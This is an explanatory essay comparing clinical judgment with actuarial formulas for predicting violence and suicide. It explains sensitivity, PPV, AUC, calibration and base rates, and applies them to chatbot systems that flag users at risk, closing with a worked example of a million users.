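# Clinical and Actuarial Prediction of Violence and Suicide, and What the Evidence Means for AI Systems That Flag Users at Risk

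## What clinical and actuarial prediction are, and how accuracy is measured

Clinical and actuarial prediction are two ways of forecasting what a person will do. In clinical prediction, someone, usually a professional such as a psychiatrist or parole officer, weighs the facts of a case in their head and reaches a conclusion. In actuarial prediction, also called mechanical prediction, a fixed rule, table or equation turns the facts into a forecast, so the same facts always produce the same forecast. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, on outcomes ranging from parole violation to violence.

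Companies that run chatbots now face a version of the same problem. When software flags a message that looks like a threat or a farewell, someone has to decide whether the user is at risk and how to respond, such as by showing a crisis-line number, asking an employee to read the conversation, or calling the police. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) cite OpenAI's 2025 count of more than 1.2 million users a week whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to measure suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide) by evidence-based methods and to refer users who express it to crisis services. The right response can range from a supportive conversation to same-day evaluation and an ambulance. Krishnan and colleagues argue that a uniform response will either exhaust crisis services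 by treating every disclosure as an emergency or fail people in immediate danger by treating every disclosure mildly.

A prediction method can be much more accurate than the alternatives and still not be accurate enough to justify acting on its predictions, for example by sending someone to a person's home.

### One patient, three methods

Martin is an invented patient. He is 34 and has spent two months on a psychiatric ward. He has two convictions for assault, the more recent one from seven years ago. He drinks heavily when he is out of hospital, and he stopped taking his medication after both earlier discharges. His sister has offered him a room. Last week he told a nurse that his old neighbour had it coming. The staff must decide by Friday whether to discharge him, and they want to know whether he will be physically violent in the next year.

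A psychiatrist who relies on clinical judgment reads the file, talks to Martin for an hour, perhaps discusses him at a case conference, and concludes that he is safe to go. Asked why, the psychiatrist might mention Martin's apparent calm and the sister. A colleague with the same file might focus on the neighbour instead. No rule determines how much any of these facts should count. This is usually called unstructured judgment. Roychowdhury and Adshead (2014), in *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, find the name a little misleading because a clinician may well follow a structure, though it varies between clinicians and even between one clinician's patients.

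Actuarial prediction does not need the interview. A clerk uses the file to fill in a form that assigns points for each past assault, for Martin's age and for his drinking. If his points total 11, and a table shows that 35% of earlier patients with 11 points were violent within a year, the forecast is 35%. The remark about the neighbour counts only if the form has a line for threats. The best-known actuarial instrument in forensic work is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), whose developers want it to replace existing practice completely.

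Structured professional judgment lies between these. Its most common tool for violence is the HCR-20, a set of guidelines built around 20 risk factors. *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3* (Minoudis, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes ten factors about the person's history, five about their recent and current functioning, and five about their prospects given their plans. The assessor rates each as present, possibly or partially present, or not present. Next comes a formulation, an account of how these factors might lead to violence in this particular case, including whom Martin might hurt, over what period and how badly. The assessor then uses their own judgment to decide on a risk level. The *HCR V3 Rating Sheet* (Mental Health, Law, and Policy Institute, 2013) has separate low, moderate and high boxes for future violence, serious physical harm and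 imminent violence. The assessor may tick "high" because of a single factor, which for Martin might be the neighbour.

Skeem and Monahan's *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (2011) places these methods on a scale by how much of the assessment follows set rules. It divides an assessment into four steps: choosing the risk factors, measuring them, combining them, and producing the final estimate. Clinical judgment leaves all four to the assessor, the HCR-20 sets rules for the first two, and the VRAG sets rules for all four. A few instruments, such as the Classification of Violence Risk, set rules for all but the last step, because their developers advise that a professional review the result in case the instrument leaves out a rare but important fact.

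Researchers typically convert HCR-20 ratings into scores of 0, 1 or 2, and sometimes add them up. When they test the total, they are testing an actuarial score made from HCR-20 items, not the judgment that a clinician using the guidelines would give to a court.

### Collecting facts and combining them

Every prediction requires someone to collect facts and then combine them, and the old dispute between clinical and actuarial prediction is only about how to combine them. Grove and Meehl (1996) emphasize this in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* because critics kept misreading the argument as a claim that test scores beat interviews. Either kind of information can be combined by judgment, which is the clinical method, or by formula, which is the actuarial one. A psychologist can interpret a personality-test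 profile informally or enter its scores into an equation. A team can discuss a social worker's case history, or a clerk can code it into an actuarial table.

A formula can use a clinician's impression as an input. If a nurse writes "uncooperative" in Martin's chart, the formula can add points to his score for that word, just as it can for a conviction. Grove and Meehl give the example of a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. One of its 30 items was a psychiatrist's opinion on whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. That opinion was impressionistic, but the method was still mechanical because the weights were fixed in advance.

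A clinician may still have to make the ratings that go into a formula, and make them well. A mechanical procedure can also be a poor one, because Grove and Meehl include any procedure with exactly reproducible output, even a single variable cut at an arbitrary point. A list of alarming words that an engineer wrote quickly would qualify, even if nobody had ever checked it against what later happened to users.

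Practitioners often reply that they use both methods. This is sensible in research, as Grove and Meehl say, because clinical experience suggests new items for the formula and statistics can educate the clinician. But on Friday Martin either leaves or stays. If the score and the psychiatrist's judgment conflict, somebody has to choose between them, and whoever overrides the score is relying on clinical judgment. The same problem arises when a professional reviews an actuarial result. Skeem and Monahan noted that there was little evidence on how often clinicians changed the estimate, or why.

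### Accuracy in a group of 1,000

All three methods can end in a flag or no flag. Researchers measure accuracy by counting how often these results match what later happens. Roychowdhury and Adshead give an invented example of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 turn out to be violent. The base rate, the share of the group who have the outcome within the given time, is 10%.

| | Violent | Not violent | Total |
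|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have the outcome, and a method flags 90 of them along with 90 of the other 900. Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the method flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 90 of 180, or 50%. The other 90 flags are false alarms.

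People often confuse sensitivity with PPV. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference by direction in time. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated backward from the outcome, which nobody knows when the flag is raised, while PPV is calculated forward from the flag. PPV is therefore the relevant measure for an employee reviewing a flagged conversation.

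The positive likelihood ratio links the two. It is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, in this case 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, and it is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of the outcome. In the whole group the odds of violence are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. Among the flagged they are 90 to 90, or 1 to 1, which is nine times higher. (Bayes' rule is the general form of this step.)

The tool's PPV of 50% is five times what tossing a coin would achieve. A coin would flag about 500 of the patients, about 50 of them violent, so its PPV would be 10%, the same as the base rate. Roychowdhury and Adshead call a PPV of 50% no better than tossing a coin. Their comparison is misleading, but their underlying worry still holds, because half of the people whom staff might detain on the tool's evidence would have harmed nobody. Singh (2013), in *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence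 Risk Assessment*, defines the "number needed to detain" as the inverse of PPV, which here is two detentions for each violent person detained.

Other measures can make a method look better than it is. Negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who do not have the outcome, is 810 of 820, or almost 99%, but it is this high partly because 90% of the whole group are not violent. Overall accuracy, the share of all 1,000 people whom the method classifies correctly, is 90%. A rule that flagged nobody would also be 90% accurate, even though it would miss all 100 people who are violent.

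These figures all depend on the threshold, the level of risk at which the method flags a patient. A lower threshold catches more of the 100 violent patients but raises more false alarms among the other 900. Since most tools yield a score, researchers usually summarize accuracy across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at each possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

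The AUC can be worked out from the table by treating the flag as a two-step score. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 ways to pair a violent patient with a non-violent one. In 72,900 pairs only the violent patient has a flag. In 16,200 pairs the two are tied, and a tie counts as half. That makes 81,000 out of 90,000, an AUC of 0.90. (It equals the sensitivity only because sensitivity and specificity happen to match in this example.)

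If 8,100 more non-violent patients join the group and resemble the first 900 in every respect, the scores separate violent from non-violent patients exactly as well as before, so the AUC is still 0.90. But false alarms rise from 90 to 900, and the PPV drops from 50% to 9%. No one can work out a PPV from an AUC without also knowing the base rate and the threshold. In practice, the added patients would seldom resemble the original group so closely, and Singh warns that sensitivity and specificity can also shift when the base rate does.

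Calibration is the agreement between stated risks and observed frequencies. Of people given a 10% risk, about 10% should have the outcome. If the staff had received a figure of 50% for every flagged patient in the table and 1.2% for every other patient, those figures would be well calibrated, since 90 of 180 and 10 of 820 were violent. If a programming error then divided every figure by 100, the AUC would stay the same, because it depends only on the order of the scores. But a patient whose true risk is 50% would now have a stated risk of 0.5%, too low to prompt action. Van Calster and colleagues use the same error, in a model for ovarian tumours, to show that the AUC does not measure calibration.

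Conversely, a forecast of 10% for each of the 1,000 patients is calibrated but useless for choosing among them, with an AUC of 0.5. A rating of "high risk" alone can't be tested for calibration, because it states no probability. PPV is an observed proportion that can be computed without a stated risk, so it is better kept separate from calibration, although Singh classes it as a calibration measure.

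### Statement, state and act

All of these measures require an outcome to count, and in work on conversations that outcome may be any of three things: what a message expresses, whether its author is suicidal now, or whether the author will make an attempt in a later period, such as the next month. Suppose a user types "I won't be here on Monday." The user may be expressing suicidal intent, but may also be going on holiday or quoting a character in a story. A second reader can check the first reader's interpretation of the message against the text. To learn the user's present state, someone has to talk to them, and they may not answer truthfully. Only follow-up can establish whether they later make an attempt.

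Researchers use the word "risk" for all of these. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) defines suicide risk detection as classifying texts by whether they express suicidal ideation. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025) defines four "risk levels" by what a post contains, and its "attempt" level covers posts that mention a past attempt. Krishnan and colleagues use the same four level names, but their top level also includes goodbyes and plans for immediate action, and their psychiatrist graded the danger to the author instead of the harmfulness of the content. That grade comes closer to describing the person's state, but the psychiatrist inferred it from a single post.

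*Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums* claims to predict ideation, not attempts, because the researchers did not know whether any of the people who wrote the posts had died by suicide. That caution should be more common. Even ideation here means what annotators judged to be ideation in a post. Annotators can also exclude ambiguous posts, which a working system cannot do. For *Beyond text*, a study of Reddit posts, they left out ambiguous cases when they could not reliably infer what the writer intended.

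*Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examined a dataset built from hospital notes and concluded that its labels record documented evidence of suicidality, which is an indirect measure of the patient's condition even though a clinician has met the patient. A note about past suicidal thoughts can carry the same "present" label as a note about current ones. A system built on the data also merges cases in which intent was unclear with cases in which the notes ruled it out.

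Douglas and Skeem (2005), in *Violence Risk Assessment*, distinguish risk status, which is how a person's risk compares with other people's, from risk state, which is how that person's risk now compares with their own risk at other times. Martin's convictions keep his status much the same all year, while his state changes with his drinking, his medication and how things stand with the neighbour. A forecast based mainly on history may correctly identify people who are likely to act but help little in predicting when. A sudden change in someone's messages might help with the timing, but many people in an acute state never act on it, and a person who does act may have typed nothing beforehand.

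California's requirement concerns ideation, a state of mind that software has to infer from statements. A company that calls the police to prevent an attack or a suicide is relying on a forecast of an act. If the table's two columns were headed "a psychiatrist reads the message as suicidal" and "a psychiatrist does not", the sensitivity, specificity and AUC would all still be 90%, but the share of flagged users who go on to attempt suicide could be almost anything.

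## Comparisons between expert judgment and formulas since the 1920s

In 1928 the Illinois State Board of Parole published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons. Burgess took 21 facts about each parolee, such as the type of crime, the sentence, the offender's age and the number of earlier offences. Experts had already classed these as good or bad signs, and Burgess counted them, giving each equal weight. Three prison psychiatrists also forecast how parolees would do. According to Grove and Meehl, who know of no earlier comparison of the two methods, the psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting success on parole and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left a sizable share of cases undecided, while Burgess's method gave a forecast for everyone. If the undecided cases were the hard ones, even the psychiatrists'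 small lead in predicting success overstates their accuracy.

Sarbin (1943) gave the experts a bigger advantage. College counsellors predicted the grades of incoming students, and their predictions were compared with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school record. The counsellors had both of those, along with further test scores, a personality inventory, an interviewer's notes and an eight-page form on matters such as hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. They then interviewed the student themselves. The two methods were about equally accurate for women, but the equation did better for men, accounting for 8% more of the variation in grades.

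The gap was much wider for Wittman's 1941 electroshock scale. Wittman used judgment, based on earlier studies, to weight the scale's items, which included one on "anal" or "oral" character. The psychiatric staff made their forecasts at a conference before treatment began.

| Outcome after treatment | Scale correct | Psychiatrists correct | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission | 90% | 52% | 56 |
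| Much improved | 86% | 41% | 66 |
| Improved | 75% | 36% | 51 |
| Slightly improved | 46% | 34% | 31 |
| Unimproved | 85% | 49% | 139 |

Over all 343 patients, that works out to about 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. A staff meeting also judged the outcomes, so some of the people grading the results probably knew the forecasts, which should have helped the psychiatrists. Later studies rarely found a gap this wide.

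### Meehl's review and the 136 studies

By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, about 20 studies had compared expert judgment with formulas. Meehl wanted both methods to use the same data. He also wanted to be sure that a formula's accuracy did not come from chance patterns in the sample used to build it, which is called overfitting. The formula did as well as the clinician or better in every study but one. Grove and Meehl say that the exception, a 1953 study with inflated test statistics, should have counted as a tie.

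The book alarmed clinicians and prompted new studies. Many of the researchers, including Meehl, hoped for results against the formulas. William Grove and four colleagues later combined this literature in a meta-analysis, which Grove and Meehl summarized in 1996 and the team published in full in 2000. They included studies published in English since the 1920s that concerned health or human behaviour and reported the accuracy of at least one human forecast and one mechanical one. They excluded comparisons in which the two methods had judged different people, including some in which clinicians could reserve judgment while the formula had to predict for everyone. They also excluded studies in which each method drew on information unavailable to the other. They kept studies in which the clinician had all the information used in the formula and more, and most of the included studies were of this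 kind. In no study did the formula use more information than the clinician had.

That left 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. The outcomes included diagnoses, bankruptcies, parole violation and violence. The judges ranged from people with no experience to medical specialists. The most advanced formulas were pattern-recognition programs, which were very different from language models.

To compare results in different units, the team converted them all to one scale and took the median difference within each study. They chose 0.1 on this scale, somewhat arbitrarily, as the smallest difference that might matter in practice. A difference of 0.1 is equivalent to a clinician being right 50% of the time and a formula 60%, or to their predictions having correlations of .50 and .57 with the outcome. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Near the top of the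 range, a smaller gain in accuracy, from about 90% to 95%, produces the same difference on the scale.

By this standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly equal, and 8 favoured the clinician. The formula therefore roughly matched or beat the clinician in 94% of studies, but in just over half it did not win by a useful margin. The median study was among the ties, probably close to the threshold for favouring the formula, so the formula's typical advantage was probably a little under ten percentage points where the clinician was right about half the time.

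Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count for the formula because formulas usually cost less. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Lower cost is a good reason to choose the formula in a tie, but it isn't evidence that the formula is more accurate. The better evidence on accuracy is that the formula did better in 64 of the 72 studies with a clear winner, which would be very unlikely if the two methods were equally good. The team had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but the eight studies in which clinicians did better had no type of outcome or profession in common. More experience or training made almost no difference to how clinicians fared against the formula.

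When clinicians have more information than the formula and still predict less accurately, the formula's win is more convincing, because missing facts can't explain why the clinicians did worse. The cause is less clear when the clinicians do better. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) discusses an intensive-care study in which a doctor who had examined the patients predicted their survival better than a scoring system did. The doctor might have combined the facts better or just had better facts. A later version of the scoring system outperformed such judgments.

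### Later reviews of violence, suicide and medicine

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) pooled 67 studies of mental health practitioners from 56 years of research. In their most stringent sample, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than the clinicians. For violent or criminal behaviour the advantage was 17%, according to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment*. Statistical methods had a smaller advantage when clinicians knew the base rate. Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence for statistical superiority "not overwhelming" and urged both sides to be more temperate.

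People who assess violence risk have cited these two meta-analyses in hundreds of papers, but the evidence in them is too limited to justify that reliance. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021), in *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?*, note that each included ten or fewer studies of offending, and that those studies tested statistical models built for research, not the instruments that clinicians use. Viljoen's team examined nine reviews and the 46 original studies behind them, and rated 89% of the studies at high risk of bias. In 41% of the studies, researchers had no record of a clinician's forecast and inferred one from a legal decision, such as a recommendation for release, even though such decisions depend on more than risk.

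Some of these flaws favoured the formulas. Most of the clinicians were making real decisions, and if they judged a patient dangerous, they might take precautions that kept the patient from becoming violent, which would make a correct forecast look wrong. Researchers made the structured ratings, which led to no action. Nine of the ten studies that used statistical models typically had not tested them on new people. In an earlier reanalysis, such models had an AUC of .89 in the sample used to build them and .71 in a new one.

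The same group then made the missing comparison in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered review of studies that directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment. It included 31 studies covering 45,673 judgments. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did, even after the team accounted for risk of bias and differences in setting. For violence, this is much stronger evidence in favor of the tools than the older meta-analyses provide.

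There is less evidence for suicide. Grove and Meehl list parole violation and violence among the outcomes in their 136 studies, but not suicide, and both of Viljoen's reviews are about offending. The claim that formulas beat clinicians at predicting suicide therefore rests mainly on the general pattern across outcomes.

That pattern is weakest in medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 46 comparisons across 13 conditions. In 36 of them, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination compared to prognostic clinical prediction models* (2024) covers 41 studies of predicting patient outcomes. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. Of 124 usable comparisons, 31 favoured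 the models, 35 (28%) favoured the clinicians and the rest showed no significant difference. The models were better calibrated, though only four studies compared calibration. Almost all 41 studies also had a high risk of bias, but their results are hard to reconcile with the claim that clinicians almost never outperform models. Doctors may do comparatively well because they can examine the patient and often find out how the case ends.

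### Why formulas usually do better

Formulas are more consistent than people. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their profiles on a long personality questionnaire. He fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings, without using the true diagnoses, so that it copied how that clinician weighed the scales. According to Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, in 26 of 29 cases the equation predicted the true diagnoses better than the clinician it copied. Grove and Meehl say it did so in all 29. The equations contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, and did better because they applied each clinician's policy consistently. The gain is small, but it has appeared in 15 studies.

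People also combine facts badly, even when they have picked the right ones. Dawes describes a study by Einhorn (1972) in which expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal, and rated its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but an equation that used the doctors' codes did predict survival.

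Feedback is the other part of the explanation. A researcher can check a formula against recorded outcomes and adjust it, but a clinician seldom learns what became of a patient years later and may misremember the original forecast. But when Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback over 861 trials, they still did much worse than an equation that added up four variables with equal weights. As Viljoen and colleagues recount, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that lay people could match COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, but the participants learned whether they were right after each of 50 forecasts. When Lin and colleagues (2020) withheld that feedback, which practising clinicians almost never get so quickly, the tools did significantly better.

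### Why crude weights do nearly as well

A formula can predict better than experts even if its weights are not very good. Dawes showed this using faculty members' later ratings of psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's original opinions correlated .19 with those ratings. A formula combining test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of .38 when its weights were statistically fitted and .48 when the three factors were weighted equally.

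The committee's figure is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the rating scale changed slightly from year to year. The comparison also does not prove that equal weights are better than the best weights. The fitted weights came from half the sample, and weights estimated from so few people partly reflect chance patterns in that group. Dawes estimates that a formula needs 15 or 20 people for each predictor before fitted weights predict better than equal weights.

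Simple arithmetic shows why so little is lost. Suppose that past assaults (A) and drinking (D) both predict violence. On a common scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, they correlate at .3 with each other. Suppose too that the best formula gives assaults twice the weight, so that the score is 2A + D, but a clerk who doesn't know this uses A + D. The correlation between the two scores is

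3.9 / √(6.2 × 2.6) ≈ 0.97,

where 3.9 is their covariance and 6.2 and 2.6 are their variances. If the best score correlates .40 with later violence, the clerk's correlates 0.97 × .40, or about .39. (Multiplying works here because the errors of the best formula are unrelated to A and D.) But if the clerk gets the direction wrong and subtracts drinking, the figure falls to about .10.

Someone has to know which facts matter and whether each makes the outcome more or less likely, and Dawes thinks experts are good at this. Across the 136 studies in Grove's meta-analysis, formulas with fitted weights did best and simple sums of raw scores did less well, which also limits the argument for equal weights.

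### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to formulas. In his example, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. Anyone who then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast should no longer trust the formula. Clinicians argue that their cases are full of such facts, each too rare to be in the formula but decisive when it occurs.

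Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians can't usually be right in most of their disagreements with a formula. Suppose a clinician and a formula each predict whether 100 patients will be violent, and they agree on 80. They must be equally accurate on those 80. In each of the other 20 cases, exactly one of them is right, so if the clinician is right in 12, the clinician makes four more correct predictions than the formula overall. But studies seldom find that clinicians are more accurate than formulas.

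This argument has a gap, which Grove and Meehl acknowledge. Many disagreements arise because the clinician weighs the ordinary facts inconsistently, not because of a special fact. Suppose that only five of the 20 disagreements were deliberate overrides, and the clinician was right in four of them but in only five of the other 15. The formula is right more often, 11 to 9, yet a formula combined with just those five overrides would have been right in 14 of the 20. Overrides could therefore improve on the formula even when the totals favor the formula. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated deliberate overrides from other disagreements.

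A few studies have directly tested whether people who have a formula can improve on it. Dawes and colleagues describe one in which people had to pick which candidate had been voted baseball's most valuable player. They knew that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Both experts and non-experts scored lower than they would have by always following this rule, and the experts did worse than the non-experts, apparently because they followed it less often. Goldberg had found the same with experts who had a simple rule for diagnosing psychosis.

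Dawes also tested this on colleagues at Oregon. The department had decided to screen out applicants below a cut-off score, but Dawes passed along any who seemed to have a special strength that the score missed, without telling the admissions committee. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every such applicant, someone above the cut-off had a comparable strength.

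These settings are few and don't include a psychiatric ward, but the results still support Grove and Meehl's advice to override a formula rarely, and only in cases like the broken leg, where both the fact and its consequence are close to certain. If a stroke had left Martin, the invented patient, unable to move, the staff should ignore his score. His remark that the neighbour had it coming doesn't meet that standard, because the nurse may have misheard it and nobody knows how often people who say such things go on to attack someone. The remark deserves a follow-up conversation, and it could be added to the formula if it turns out to predict violence. The psychiatrist's confidence is little help in deciding whether to override the score. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, which covers 1,485 clinicians, found only a small link between confidence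 and accuracy.

### Other objections

*Risk Assessment and Release Decision-Making*, an editorial about releasing forensic patients and prisoners, says there is no need to choose between clinical and actuarial methods. But when the two conflict, as with Martin's discharge, someone still has to choose unless a fixed rule combines them. Dawes and colleagues cite a business study by Blattberg and Hoch (1990), which recommended giving the model's forecast and the manager's equal weight. The managers had information that the models lacked. Averaging with fixed weights is itself a mechanical method, unlike letting the manager change the model's forecast at will.

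A more philosophical objection is that statistics describe groups, while a clinician has to deal with one person. Grove and Meehl ask the reader to imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette with a choice of two revolvers, one with a single round in its six chambers and the other with five. The odds matter to the prisoner even though he will play only once. Choosing the right group is still difficult. At 75, Meehl's chance of dying within a year went up when his heart-valve lesion was counted and down when his daily five-mile walk was. Each added fact gave a different figure that was correct for a narrower group. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 groups, most of them too small to give a stable rate. Clinicians who draw on their experience of similar patients have the same difficulty, and they don't write down which patients they have in mind.

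Defenders of clinical judgment also say that the studies used poor clinicians. Grove and Meehl reply that the best clinician in a study typically only matched the formula or did slightly better, and that anyone who claims to be that good should produce a track record. Their reply is convincing about skill, but it doesn't address the criticism in Viljoen's 2021 review that many studies of offending never measured a clinician's forecast. The 2025 meta-analysis of direct comparisons answers that criticism.

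### How accurate the better method is

A formula can predict better than experts without predicting well, as a study of parole in Pennsylvania shows. Carroll and colleagues (1982) followed up prisoners whom interviewers had rated on their prospects and their risk of further crime before the parole board decided. The board departed from the interviewer's recommendation in only one of 743 decisions. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, for example by breaking the terms of parole or committing a new crime. The interviewers' ratings predicted none of these outcomes, and their highest correlation was .06. A formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached a correlation of .22.

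The formula was clearly more accurate, but a correlation of .22 is low. If a yes-or-no flag with that correlation marked a quarter of the parolees, only about four in ten of those marked would fail within the year, compared with one in four of all parolees. Dawes and colleagues note that even the best models in most of these studies reach correlations of only .3 or .4, partly because much of what decides an outcome, such as which old friends a parolee runs into in the first few days, hasn't happened yet when the forecast is made.

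Suicide is even harder to predict. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* cites a review of 17 models that classified people accurately overall, but whose "accuracy of predicting a future suicide event is near zero".

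## How base rates decide what an alarm means

When an outcome is rare enough, a method can classify almost everyone correctly and still be wrong about almost everyone it flags, as the review of suicide models found. If one person in 10,000 will have the outcome and a method wrongly flags 1% of the others, it is right about 99% of people but raises about 100 false alarms for every true one.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

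In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a flag multiplied the odds of violence by nine. The general rule comes from counting the flags. Suppose there are N people, and a share p of them will have the outcome. The method flags N × p × sensitivity of those people, and N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) of everyone else. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flagged person will have the outcome, and N cancels out:

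odds after a flag = p / (1 − p) × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The first fraction is the odds before the flag, and the second is the positive likelihood ratio. The PPV equals the odds after the flag divided by one plus those odds. Odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, give a PPV of 0.25 / 1.25, which is 20%.

Only the second fraction depends on how good the method is. In the lecture slides *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, Vrieze (2016) applies a test with a likelihood ratio of 8.75 in two clinics. A patient who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having the disease in the clinic where 1% of patients have it, and about a 74% chance in the clinic where 25% do.

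The rule also shows how accurate a method must be for its flags to indicate a high risk. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021), in *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*, start from a risk of 1%, which is higher than the risk of suicide in most populations. A flag needs a likelihood ratio of 11 to raise that risk to 10%, 33 to raise it to 25% and 99 to raise it to 50%. They doubt that suicide prediction can reach the higher ratios.

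### Meehl and Rosen's standard

A year after Meehl published his book on clinical and statistical prediction, he and Rosen argued in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955) that a psychological test should produce more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Nobody could check this for most published tests because, they wrote, researchers had "virtually never reported" the base rates. Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954) had already used suicide to make the point about base rates and extended it to any infrequent event.

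Using the base rate alone means making the same prediction for everyone. If a clinic predicts "no" for every patient, it is wrong only about the patients who have the outcome. Each true flag from a test removes one of those errors, and each false flag adds one. The test is therefore more accurate than predicting "no" for everyone only if more than half of its flags are true, that is, if its PPV is above 50%.

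A valid test can easily be less accurate than giving everyone the same answer. Vrieze gives figures for a scale that detects exaggerated symptoms, taken from a long personality questionnaire called the MMPI. In a group where 45% of people were exaggerating, the scale classified 82% of them correctly, while answering "no" for everyone would have been right 55% of the time. At a base rate of 16%, the scale's accuracy fell to 74%, below the 84% from answering "no" for everyone. Out of 100 people at that base rate, the scale would catch all 16 who exaggerated, but it would also flag about 26 who didn't.

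This test works well for checking a claim about accuracy, but it is a poor way to judge whether a tool is worth using because it counts a missed suicide and an unnecessary phone call as equally bad. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic analysis in which a positive predictive value of 0.8% for suicide attempts was enough to make safety planning and a phone call cost-effective.

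Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues confusing sensitivity with PPV, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*. Physicians make the same mistake. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes how researchers asked 60 doctors and senior students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it with a false positive rate of 5%. Almost half said that someone who tests positive has a 95% chance of having the disease. Only 11 gave the right answer, which is about 2% because about 50 healthy people test positive for every person with the disease.

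People ignore some base rates more than others. In another problem from Tversky and Kahneman, a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was blue. If 85% of the city's cabs are green, the chance that it was blue is only 41%, but people typically answer 80%. In a version where green cabs instead cause 85% of the accidents, the typical answer drops to 60%, even though the arithmetic is the same. Apparently people use a base rate more readily when it suggests a cause, such as reckless drivers. An employee reading a flagged conversation may have the same trouble, since the fact that nearly all users are harmless doesn't seem to explain the words on the screen.

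### An example with a million users

This example assumes that a million people use a chatbot in a given week and that ten of them are preparing serious violence. It also assumes that 0.15% express suicidal intent, a figure from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Two detectors scan the conversations, one for each problem. A second review then checks every flag, keeping 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. All the accuracy figures are assumptions too, and they may be too optimistic. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that its classifier sometimes underestimates how severe a message is.

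| Per million users in a week | Suicidal intent | Preparing serious violence |
|---|---|---|
| Users concerned (assumed) | 1,500 | 10 |
| Sensitivity (assumed) | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity (assumed) | 99% | 99.9% |
| True flags | 1,350 | 9 |
| False flags | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
| PPV | about 12% | about 0.9% |
| True flags left after review | 1,080 | about 7 |
| False flags left after review | about 500 | about 50 |
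| PPV after review | about 68% | about 13% |

The violence detector is much more accurate than the suicide detector, with a false positive rate of 0.1% instead of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 900 instead of 90. Its PPV is still far lower because users preparing violence are 150 times rarer in this example. To reach a PPV of 50% before any review, it could raise only about nine false flags per million users, which would require a specificity of 99.9991%.

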